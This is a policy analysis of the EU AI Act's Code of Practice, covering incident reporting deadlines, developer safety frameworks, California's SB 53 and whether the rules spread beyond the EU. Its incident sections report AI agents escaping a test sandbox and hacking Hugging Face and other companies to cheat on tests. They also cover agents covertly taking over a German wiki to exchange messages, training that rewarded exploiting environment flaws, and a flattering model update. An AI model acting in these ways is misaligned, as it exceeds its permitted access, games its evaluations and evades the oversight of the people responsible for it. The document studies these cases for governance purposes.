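A signatory must search for incidents as well as respond to complaints. Besides monitoring its models after release, it must review sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. It must also make it easy for users, companies that build on its models and other third parties to report incidents, either to the company or directly to the authorities. It must keep the resulting records for at least five years.

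These duties matter because the AI Office depends heavily on companies to notice incidents. A provider can't report an incident it hasn't found, and the reporting deadlines start only once it becomes aware that its model was involved.

### Deadlines and contents of the reports

The first report goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline depends on the harm.

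| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

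The Code allows later reports only in "exceptional circumstances". A company has twice as long to report a death as a breach, probably because it often takes longer to establish whether a model contributed to a death, and because the authorities can do more with an early warning of a breach, when an intruder may still be active.

The initial report covers the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available material on the model's role, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company can say in the report what it does not yet know, which makes a two-day deadline realistic.

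The company can submit the two most demanding items later. One is a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The other is the related patterns found through monitoring.

Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an updated report at least every four weeks. It must submit a final report with all nine items within 60 days of the resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The company first judges for itself whether it has done enough, but it gains little by delaying that judgement because it must keep sending updates in the meantime.

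The Commission published a template for serious incident reports in November 2025, with guidance on what to include, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

### What developers had published before

In the same month, four months after the Code was published, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found no frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI.

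Some of these companies had made narrower promises. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than the company's second safety level provided. Google aimed, and still aims, to alert authorities if a model at one of its critical levels posed an unmitigated risk to the public. Both promises depended on how capable a model was, so neither would have applied to a less capable model that had already caused harm.

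OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also published reports on criminals and state-linked groups that tried to misuse their models. OpenAI began doing so in February 2024. These reports describe real cases and how the companies responded, but the companies choose which cases to publish and when. Through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the three companies and Meta had agreed to share information with each other on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It is unclear how much they have used this agreement.

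OpenAI was better prepared than its public documents suggested. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had formal response plans, on-call staff and the ability to withdraw a model update worldwide. It had used that ability in 2025, after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI's later compliance document therefore probably formalised an existing practice and connected it to legal reporting duties.

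### OpenAI's incident response plan

OpenAI describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. A separate plan for cybersecurity incidents may cover some reportable events.

OpenAI first detects possible incidents through automated monitoring, employees, user feedback, regulators, the press, or reviews of activity on and off its platform. Staff then decide whether the event is an AI safety incident and how severe it is, and alert the relevant teams. Response teams contain the incident and investigate its cause, scope and impact. OpenAI then works on longer-term solutions and may hold a retrospective. As part of the response, it assesses whether it must report the incident to anyone outside the company.

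These channels match the Code's requirements fairly well, but OpenAI promises only to report "within the required deadlines" and gives no number of days. The AI Act itself sets no numerical deadline for these reports, so the five-day deadline for reporting a breach comes only from the Code. OpenAI says it also considers its voluntary commitments, which would include the Code, when it decides whether to contact outsiders, but listing the Code's deadlines would be clearer.

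OpenAI says it will gather information for the report from "the investigation and remediation phase". If staff waited for that phase to end before reporting, they could easily miss a deadline of two or five days. The Code expects an early, incomplete report followed by updates, and OpenAI's public text mentions neither.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers the response to safety incidents, but Anthropic's announcement of the framework mentions this only briefly and does not describe the steps or deadlines. A separate Anthropic policy proposal recommends that governments require developers to report critical safety incidents "soon after they occur", but it does not describe Anthropic's own procedure.

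Google does not appear to have published an equivalent of OpenAI's plan. Both companies signed the Code, so they must follow its reporting rules whether or not they publish a procedure.

### A theft of model weights

Suppose a company discovers on Monday 1 March 2027 that someone has stolen the weights of its best model. Six weeks later, it learns that a criminal used the stolen model in an attack that killed a person. It resolves both incidents on 10 May. The table shows the deadlines under the Code and California's SB 53. These are in calendar days, since the Code specifies business days where they apply.

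| Date | What happens | EU deadline | California deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The company discovers the theft | Initial report by Saturday 6 March | None |
| 6 March | It submits the initial report | Updates by 3 April and 1 May | None |
| 12 April | It learns of the death | Initial report on the death by 22 April | Report by 27 April |
| 10 May | It resolves both incidents | Final reports by 9 July | None |

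California's deadline comes so late because a theft alone does not count as a "critical safety incident" there. In its overview of AI regulations, METR lists four kinds of incident that developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days:

- a loss of control that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury
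- a model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This deadline is shorter than any in the Code. Read literally, though, the 24-hour rule would not apply to the theft on 1 March even if the thief were threatening to kill people, because the theft only becomes a critical safety incident once somebody has been hurt.

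The EU rules would give the authorities about seven weeks' more warning in this example. California's rules have one advantage, which is that their category for deceptive models does not require anyone to have been harmed. The Code has no deadline for such a case.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into the platform's systems to cheat on the test. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) called it the first documented case of an agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems. The agents downloaded private code but stole no customer data, according to *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (OECD, 2026) and later reports.

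OpenAI had disclosed the break-in by 21 July. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other companies asked for more detail, and that on 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a publication date. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, an official said on 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). That is a good sign, but it does not establish that either company met the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a cyberattack, because the official did not say when the companies contacted the Commission or whether they filed formal incident reports.

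OpenAI's technical report followed on 26 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* sets out the sequence of warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised another alert, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI conceded that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

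If the models had not yet harmed anyone, the escape in late May was probably only a near miss under the Code, and OpenAI would not have had to report it at that point. This is a weakness in the Code, because with a report the AI Office could have asked useful questions about the test environment weeks before the break-in.

OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment, which is the kind of finding a root cause analysis should produce. OpenAI published this finding about five weeks after disclosing the break-in. That is sooner than the Code would require companies to report it, and the Code does not require them to publish their incident reports.

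### The German wiki

A second OpenAI case was harder to classify. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and exchanged messages there for about two months, writing roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, although its leadership had known for weeks, according to Reuters reporting relayed by The Next Web.

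Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report. A spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, but stressed that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about planned remedies (Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*). Without the date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported on time.

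It is also unclear which deadline applied. OpenAI treated the case as misalignment, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* argues that it fits neither of the Code's obvious categories, security breaches and serious harm. The case is closer to a security breach than the article suggests, because the agents took over a website that was not theirs. But a regulator would have to show that the breach was serious, and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm.

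US law left an even larger gap. Fortune (2026) reported that no American legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. California's category for deceptive models might cover some similar cases, but a company could argue that its agents had gone unnoticed without deceiving it.

On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which explains which cases the company will disclose and what each report will contain. It came with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that OpenAI was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues internally. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can change it, but it covers harmless failures that the Code's deadlines don't apply to.

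### Whether the Act covers research

Both companies' main legal defence is that the break-ins happened during tests. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models before a company places them on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face case therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. OpenAI says the main driver of the break-in was an internal research model that it never released.

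There are several arguments on the other side. The OECD and Stan both name GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, among the models involved. If Sol was already on the EU market, the exemption would not cover OpenAI's use of it. Recital 115 of the Act, which explains the reporting duty, refers to incidents that result from a model's development or use. The ninth commitment applies "along the entire model lifecycle".

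A signatory still has a strong defence under the exemption if its model never reached the market, because a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, and the Code cannot extend the Act. A signatory that failed to report an incident involving such a model might therefore break its commitment under the Code without breaking the law.

A developer might have no duty to tell the AI Office if a model escaped before its launch, even though that model would be just as dangerous as one that escaped afterwards.

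However, an exempt incident can still matter for released models, because an incident involving a *similar* model can require an updated Model Report. If an unreleased model escapes from a test, its developer should therefore ask whether its released models could do the same. The Commission could pursue that question without first showing that the research exemption doesn't apply.

### The Commission's questions and planned investigations

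OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the office's requests to leading providers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. One security question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

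By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for further details on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests the Commission was not confident it had heard about all of them.

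Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. They also argue that the EU must be able to verify what providers declare about themselves. Incident reporting illustrates this concern, since outside researchers found the agents on the German wiki before OpenAI said anything publicly.

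On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

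## Whether the Code caused the changes

Most large developers changed their published frameworks after July 2025, but several had also revised them before then. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and a company first tried one that September. A change made after the Code might therefore have happened without it.

Few companies have said explicitly that they made a change because of the Code, so the evidence is mostly indirect. The Code's influence is suggested when a company adopts wording that is in the Code but not in its own earlier documents, when it makes a change soon after the Code appeared or just before a deadline, or when comparable companies that did not sign the Code did not make the same change. All of this evidence can mislead. Developers could comment on drafts of the Code, so shared wording may originally have been theirs, and a change made before July 2025 may have been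 a response to a draft.

### Practices older than the Code

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies for precedents for each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. Their report came out at Oxford on 11 July 2025, one day after the final Code, which has ten safety and security commitments compared with 16 in the third draft.

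Where a practice was already common, the Code recorded it rather than caused it. But five companies out of more than a dozen are a minority, so the Code could still have spread a practice to the others. A relevant passage also doesn't show that a company would comply with the Code, which Stelling and colleagues did not assess. For example, a company that only mentions outside experts has a passage relevant to external evaluation.

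*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, shows more clearly which practices were rare. Two of its authors also worked on the Oxford mapping. The study scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. Ten companies scored at least 50 per cent for their rules on whether to develop or release a model. But seven scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored zero on having an executive risk officer. None promised to let outside testers write their reports without interference.

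The Code addresses all three of these gaps, so if its signatories had since filled them, the Code would be the likely reason. OpenAI's and Google's public documents show little sign that either company has done so.

Rules that only record existing practice can still matter. When Anthropic published its compliance document, it argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their voluntary practices. If the Code has had the same effect, comparing frameworks from before and after it would not show it, because the text would have stayed the same.

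### Traces of the Code in the new documents

OpenAI comes closest to giving the Code as its reason, since it calls its compliance document the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework. Anthropic named the EU's codes of practice only after citing SB 53, and Google has given no legal reason.

The wording of OpenAI's document supports the company's stated reason. The August template from METR (2025), which did not yet cover SB 53, already had a section called "Risk acceptance determination". OpenAI uses almost the same heading, so the term almost certainly comes from the Code and not from the California law.

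Some of Google's wording also looks borrowed from the Code. In September 2025, Flynn and colleagues wrote about models that might interfere with their operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them. The Code defines loss of control with the same three verbs in the same order. The previous version of Google's framework had addressed the problem through "instrumental reasoning", meaning that a model starts to think deceptively. Flynn and colleagues also announced "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", which is close to the title of the Code's fourth commitment. Two groups of writers could have chosen such ordinary verbs independently. But Google added its manipulation threshold in the same revision, ten weeks after the Code appeared, so the Code probably influenced at least part of the revision.

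The best evidence on whether the Code caused the changes is how OpenAI and Anthropic treat harmful manipulation, because each company has a compliance document for regulators and a voluntary policy that sets out its own views. Both companies cover manipulation in the compliance document but set no threshold for it in the voluntary policy.

The Code explains these companies' changes on manipulation much better than growing concern about the risk does. The Code lists manipulation as a risk and SB 53 does not, and companies that had become more worried would probably have changed their voluntary policies too. However, OpenAI added the category without defining any tiers for it, so the evidence so far is clearer that the Code changed which risks OpenAI lists than that it changed OpenAI's practices.

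### California's SB 53

SB 53 is the main alternative explanation for the other changes. Like the Code, it calls for large developers to have a framework for severe risks, but the two differ in who sees the framework, which risks it covers and when the duty began.

| | The Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | A voluntary way to meet the AI Act's binding duties | Binding on large developers |
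| Who receives the framework | The AI Office in full, the public in summary where necessary | The public |
| Risks | Four named risks, plus others that the company identifies | Catastrophic risks, defined by the scale and type of harm |
| Start | Duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act | $1 million per violation |

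SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from a model giving expert help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The Code sets no minimum for casualties or damage. A campaign that used a model to mislead millions of voters could therefore be a systemic risk in the EU without being a catastrophic risk in California.

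The dates help show whether the Code or California's SB 53 prompted some of the changes. The governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after xAI and Google had published their revised frameworks. Both companies could have anticipated the law, but the Code was already final when they published. Anthropic's compliance document seems more closely tied to SB 53, because it appeared just before the law took effect and its announcement named the risks the law covers. OpenAI's appeared months after SB 53 took effect but before the Commission's enforcement powers did, which suggests that the European deadline mattered more.

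The effects of the two laws are harder to separate within a single document. OpenAI's definition of loss of control takes its list of crimes from SB 53. Its three tiers for that risk could serve either law, because SB 53 also expects companies to define thresholds. OpenAI's promise to explain material changes within 30 days matches a Californian deadline, but the Code also requires a changelog. OpenAI would have needed most of the document even if only one of the laws had applied.

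Only a few elements point to the Code alone:

- coverage of harmful manipulation
- an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds its current highest tier
- a Model Report for the AI Office with randomly chosen samples of test results
- independent outside testing of each systemic risk, unless an exception applies
- a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody has been hurt
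- a minimum level of security whatever risk tier a model has reached

The public documents vary in which of these elements they include. OpenAI's, for instance, commits the company to Model Reports but omits the forecast and the five-day deadline. The Code therefore either had little effect on these points or affected only documents that the AI Office alone sees.

SB 53 may make the public texts vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that California can fine a company for violating its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Violations are easier to prove when the framework is precise, so a company with a single public text for both laws has a reason to leave out details that it gives the AI Office in confidence.

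### Meta, which did not sign

Meta is the most useful comparison because it develops advanced models and publishes a framework but refused to sign the Code. But SB 53 and the AI Act both bind Meta, and the Commission suggests that non-signatories do a gap analysis, which gives Meta a reason to study the Code.

Meta's 2025 framework covered chemical and biological risks and cybersecurity. The Future of Life Institute compared version 1.1, from July 2025, with the Code and found that an unnamed "leadership team" would decide whether to release a model. The framework did not mention internal or external audits. The institute noted that the framework gave examples of safeguards, such as filtering out misuse and releasing a model in stages, but did not require a fixed set.

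In April 2026, Meta replaced this framework with a much stronger one. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced public safety reports for its models and a new section on loss of control. It gave the models' growing capability as the reason and did not mention any law.

The new version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, also makes a Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for carrying out the assessments under the Chief AI Officer. Either of them can require more tests or safeguards before a release. A model now reaches a threshold if it would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. Under the old framework, it had to "uniquely enable" one, so a model that was no more dangerous than a competitor's might not have reached the threshold.

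Parts of Meta's text resemble California's SB 53. Meta promises a confidential channel for employees to report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, which is almost exactly the wording of the law's whistleblower rules. It also plans to send summaries of its risk assessments for internal use to the relevant authorities, which the law also requires. But Meta seems to have read the Code too. It says the Director must have sufficient "human, financial, and computational resources", and the Code's Measure 8.2 lists the same three kinds of resources in the same order.

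Meta has applied the new framework to at least two models. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the residual risks of Muse Spark acceptable for use in its AI assistant. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the successor reached the "high risk" threshold before Meta added safeguards. Meta released it in July 2026 after concluding that the safeguards had reduced the residual risk in every domain to "moderate or lower". These steps came in much the same order as in the Code's cycle of testing, mitigation and acceptance.

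Meta added loss of control to the risks its framework covers, named responsible executives and published more about its risk decisions without signing the Code. This weakens the case that signing caused similar changes at other developers, though the Code may have influenced Meta indirectly.

Manipulation is the exception, because Meta's new framework does not include it among its three risk areas, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all added it to a published framework since the Code appeared. The Future of Life Institute also found that Meta ran more evaluations than before but none for manipulation. We would expect this difference if the Code had caused the signatories to add manipulation. But one company is a small comparison group, and Meta may consider the risk less serious or cover it in an unpublished document for the AI Office.

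### Outside scores before and after

If the Code had improved the published frameworks, their scores from outside assessors should have risen. In July 2025, the month the Code appeared, the Future of Life Institute published scores for five companies in its *Risk Identification* (2025) and *Risk Governance* (2025). SaferAI's study later scored the same companies in the same two areas.

| Company | Signed the chapter | Risk identification, July 2025 | Risk identification, later | Risk governance, July 2025 | Risk governance, later |
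|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 28% | 26% | 48% | 49% |
| OpenAI | Yes | 27% | 32% | 38% | 35% |
| Google | Yes | 17% | 22% | 16% | 12% |
| xAI | Yes | 5% | 22% | 23% | 16% |
| Meta | No | 33% | 23% | 15% | 15% |

Most of these differences are too small to interpret. OpenAI gained five points for risk identification without publishing a new version of its Preparedness Framework, so Google's equal gain could also be due to the scoring. Meta lost ten points, although SaferAI names only Google and xAI as having updated their frameworks during its analysis.

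xAI's gain of 17 points is more likely to be real. Its score for risk modelling, which means working out how a model could lead to harm, rose from 1 to 31 per cent. The Code requires such scenarios, and xAI published its revised framework six weeks after the Code. However, its governance score fell.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also compared the old and new texts, which is more informative than the totals. In August 2025, xAI dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. A month later, Google replaced the names of three internal councils with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". It also removed a numerical example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, from its threshold for AI research.

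These changes went against the Code, which calls for outside testing, clearly assigned responsibilities and measurable tiers. xAI and Google had both committed to the Code's safety rules, but this evidently did not stop them from weakening their public frameworks. They may have kept the missing details in their confidential frameworks. According to the study, neither company clearly justified the changes. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the companies were backing away from commitments or correcting errors.

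The study is significantly limited as evidence about the Code because it leaves out the two documents in which the Code's influence is easiest to see. It assessed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 instead of the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it described as less comprehensive, and it appeared before OpenAI's compliance document. The scores also measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is well designed or kept. Overall scores were low, from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that combined the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so many of the gaps had known solutions.

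The Future of Life Institute used a different method for its July 2026 index, in which seven experts graded companies on their wider safety practices as well as their frameworks. Overall, Meta rose from a D to a D+ and from sixth to fourth place, while xAI fell from a D to an F and from fourth to seventh. For safety frameworks alone, Meta's C- was higher than the grades of xAI and Mistral, which had both signed the chapter, but lower than those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

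The experts also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Meta has not signed the Code but did the same as the three companies that have, so competition is a more plausible cause than the Code. Some of the companies had explicitly made their pledges depend on what competitors do.

The index would be an imperfect measure of the Code's effect even if the signatories had improved. Signing the Code is one of the index's 37 indicators, so a company can earn credit just for signing. The experts who graded the companies also received, as background, a comparison of the indicators with the Code and with American state laws, including SB 53. A company that rewrote its framework to match these rules might get a better grade without becoming any safer.

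## Whether the changes apply outside the EU

The Code covers models on the EU market, but most of the companies that changed their frameworks are American and offer the same models in much of the world. A change they made to comply with the Code might therefore also protect people in Brazil or India, or it might affect only the documents they send to the AI Office.

A change can be "global" in three senses:

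- The commitment stands in the policy that governs all of the company's releases.
- The company carries out the practice on models that it releases everywhere.
- The company would keep the change if the EU rule disappeared.

A change can benefit users outside the EU even if the company has made no commitment to them. Suppose a company tests every model for manipulation only because the Code requires it, and promises this only in its confidential framework. Users in Brazil would benefit because they get the tested model. But the company would have promised them nothing, and it could stop testing if the EU repealed the rule.

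### Why EU rules might spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread through markets without a treaty. A company that must meet a strict rule in Europe often finds it cheaper to meet the same rule everywhere. In her 2020 book *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford lists five conditions for this. The market must be large, the regulator must be able to enforce its rules, and the rules must be strict. Companies must also be unable to escape the rules by moving elsewhere or to divide their products or processes cheaply between markets.

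Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the idea to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report for GovAI. They distinguished a *de facto* effect, in which companies change what they offer outside the EU, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments adopt similar rules. They tentatively concluded that parts of the AI Act would likely have both effects, and expected the *de facto* effect mainly at large American technology companies with "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants.

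Siegmann and Anderljung wrote about the Commission's original proposal, which did not yet contain the duties for models with systemic risk, so their conclusion supports a Brussels effect for the Code only by analogy. The *Code of Practice* lists Anderljung as a vice-chair of one of its working groups.

The Code meets some of Bradford's conditions better than others. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, and few developers would want to give up that market. Moving their headquarters would not exempt them, because the Act applies wherever a provider is based. However, the AI Office has few staff to enforce the rules, and companies set their own risk tiers and acceptance criteria. A company that chooses lenient criteria and applies them worldwide would spread the EU's procedure without adding much protection.

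There is little sign so far that the EU's rules have shaped law in the United States (a *de jure* effect). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an early 2026 GovAI article by Williams and Freund, says that Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in 2023, that 11 other companies followed, and that these frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California and New York as well as for the EU's rules. On this account, some of the ideas in the EU's rules came from the United States. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, credits California's SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

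The *de facto* effect is more promising. The talk *The EU Code of Practice: Towards a Global Standard for Frontier AI Risk Management* predicted that companies would change gradually, with a significant effect by mid-2026. That was about right for the published frameworks. Whether the new practices also became global depends mostly on Bradford's last condition, how hard it is for companies to keep separate practices for the EU and elsewhere.

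### What companies can confine to the EU

A company gains from limiting a safety practice to the EU only if dropping it elsewhere saves more than running two versions costs. Limiting capability tests this way would save almost nothing, because companies usually train a model once and test it before launch, and the model has the same capabilities in every country. Once a company has paid for the tests to satisfy the Code, it has the results for every other market too.

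Security works in a similar way. To protect a model, a company has to protect every copy of its weights, because a thief could steal a less protected copy kept for customers outside Europe and use it against European targets.

EU law also treats a provider's different versions of a model as one model. Under the Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes in its template, a model's lifecycle begins when its large pre-training run starts and includes any later development by the same provider. If a company gave American users a version with weaker refusal training, the Commission would therefore not consider that version a new model, and the AI Office could ask about it when examining the European one.

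Safeguards that operate when someone sends a request are easier to vary by region. A company can usually tell which country a request comes from, and it could switch off a filter for users outside the EU. It would have some reason to do so, because filters use computing power and sometimes block legitimate work. OpenAI adapts its safeguards to a model's "release and distribution strategy", which could include regional differences, though the company does not announce any. The main argument against regional filters is that people can disguise their location, and a biological attack planned outside the EU could still reach it.

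Developers can also easily make separate release decisions for the EU and other markets, and this is a bigger gap. A company that found a model's risks unacceptable under the Code could keep the model out of the EU and sell it everywhere else. Developers have already delayed or withheld releases in the EU for other reasons. Google opened its chatbot Bard to EU users in July 2023, months after users in the United States and Britain, and Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold a new multimodal model from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty.

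The Act applies only to providers that place a model on the EU market, so the AI Office would have a weak case over a model that a company never offered there. The Code's strictest consequence, having to hold a model back, is therefore one of the least certain to spread outside the EU.

Reports, notices and legal oversight are the easiest changes to limit to the EU. A company can send a Model Report to one authority without sending it to any other. OpenAI limits its rules for updating these reports to models subject to the AI Act, and its Irish subsidiary's board exercises oversight only "for EU purposes". The Code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious security breach, but it gives no one outside the EU a right to be told.

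However, a company that limits its report to the EU must still do the work behind it. It cannot honestly tell the AI Office how a model performed in a manipulation study without running the study. People elsewhere lack a regulator who reads the results and can object to them.

### The changes one by one

The table applies the three senses to the main changes at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

| Change | In a policy for all releases? | Done on models released everywhere? | Kept without the EU rule? |
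|---|---|---|---|
| Covering harmful manipulation | Google: yes. Anthropic and OpenAI: only in compliance documents | Partly. Google promises tests, Anthropic has run one, OpenAI relies on monitoring | Doubtful, but more likely at Google |
| Tiers for loss of control | Yes, but OpenAI's full set is only in its compliance document | Probably | Probably, since SB 53 covers this risk |
| Releasing a model only if its risk is acceptable | Google and OpenAI: yes. Anthropic: no longer unconditionally | Probably, but a company could split the release by region | Google and OpenAI: probably. Anthropic: only in some scenarios |
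| Model Reports and updates | No | The analysis is global, the filing is not | The filing would end, but public system cards would probably continue |
| Oversight by OpenAI's Irish board | No | No | No |
| Testing by outsiders | Only in discretionary terms | Yes, but unevenly | Probably, on terms the companies choose |
| Incident response and reporting | OpenAI: the response plan, but no deadlines | The response is global, the reports go where the law requires | The plan probably, the five-day deadline no |
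| Minimum security for model weights | Google: as a recommendation at certain levels. OpenAI: a list of controls | Yes, because one weak copy endangers the rest | Probably, because the weights are valuable |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic limits its compliance document to European users. OpenAI's applies to covered models that the company has "deployed externally", and Anthropic describes its own as covering "our frontier models". On paper, both companies' coverage of manipulation therefore extends to models they sell in Brazil, for example. But they wrote these documents to satisfy particular laws. If one of those laws were repealed, they could remove the corresponding passages without changing the policies that express their own views, whereas Google would have to weaken its only framework.

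The last column is a prediction of whether each change would last without the EU rule, which still exists. The best guide is whether something else would keep the change in place, such as another law, a voluntary policy or an older habit. Outside testing is an older habit, because developers already worked with testers before the Code. The changes on loss of control are supported by all three.

Harmful manipulation has the least support outside the EU. SB 53 does not cover it, and Anthropic and OpenAI have no threshold for it in their voluntary policies. When Anthropic set out the core of a federal transparency law in December 2025, it named CBRN harms and harms from misaligned models, but not manipulation. OpenAI wants Congress to build a federal framework on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress did what the companies propose and the EU then dropped its rule, they would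 probably have no legal reason to keep testing for manipulation.

Their general statements of support for the Code are weaker evidence, because a company can sincerely hold the Code's values and still drop a particular test. Anthropic, for example, wrote when it announced its intention to sign in July 2025 that the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, values it had "long championed".

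Signatories can also leave a code. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that legal benefits "overwhelmingly compelled" companies to adopt earlier EU codes, such as the one on disinformation. Yet Twitter left the disinformation code in 2023, when it was still voluntary. A developer that left the AI Code would still have its duties under the Act, so it would gain less from leaving than from a repeal of the Act.

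### The case for separate documents

Google has a single framework, so a change made for the EU applies worldwide almost automatically. Anthropic and OpenAI can confine such a change to a second document. Both companies defend this as a way to separate the legal minimum from their own judgement.

OpenAI treats its Frontier Governance Framework as the legal baseline and uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. Anthropic adopted a similar principle in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. When legal requirements go beyond the policy or differ from it, Anthropic addresses them in separate documents, because it did not want the policy to grow to "address every obligation we face".

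Keeping separate documents makes some sense. California defines catastrophic risk much more broadly than Anthropic does, so a single document would need both definitions, and readers would have to work out which one triggered each safeguard. Companies can also revise a voluntary policy quickly, as Anthropic has done.

California's fines for violating a published framework probably matter as well. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with ambitious goals for security and other areas, but says these "are not hard commitments". If such goals were legally binding, the company would have a strong incentive to choose easier ones.

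### The objection from GovAI researchers

Some researchers at GovAI, writing for themselves and not for the organization, disagree. The post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says "we don't think that separation was necessary", and so tentatively welcomes Google's apparent decision not to write a separate compliance framework. An earlier post on the same Substack, by the same author and his colleagues, also argued that the separation was unnecessary.

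One argument for this view is that a developer could include both its legal minimum and any further commitments in a single document and mark which is which, as METR does with the colour key in its template.

Having two documents also makes a company harder to hold to account, since readers have to compare them to find out what it has promised. If a promise is only in the voluntary policy, the company can withdraw it without legal consequence. If the promise were in the legal text, the company could still withdraw it, but would have to justify doing so and could be fined for breaking it while it was in force.

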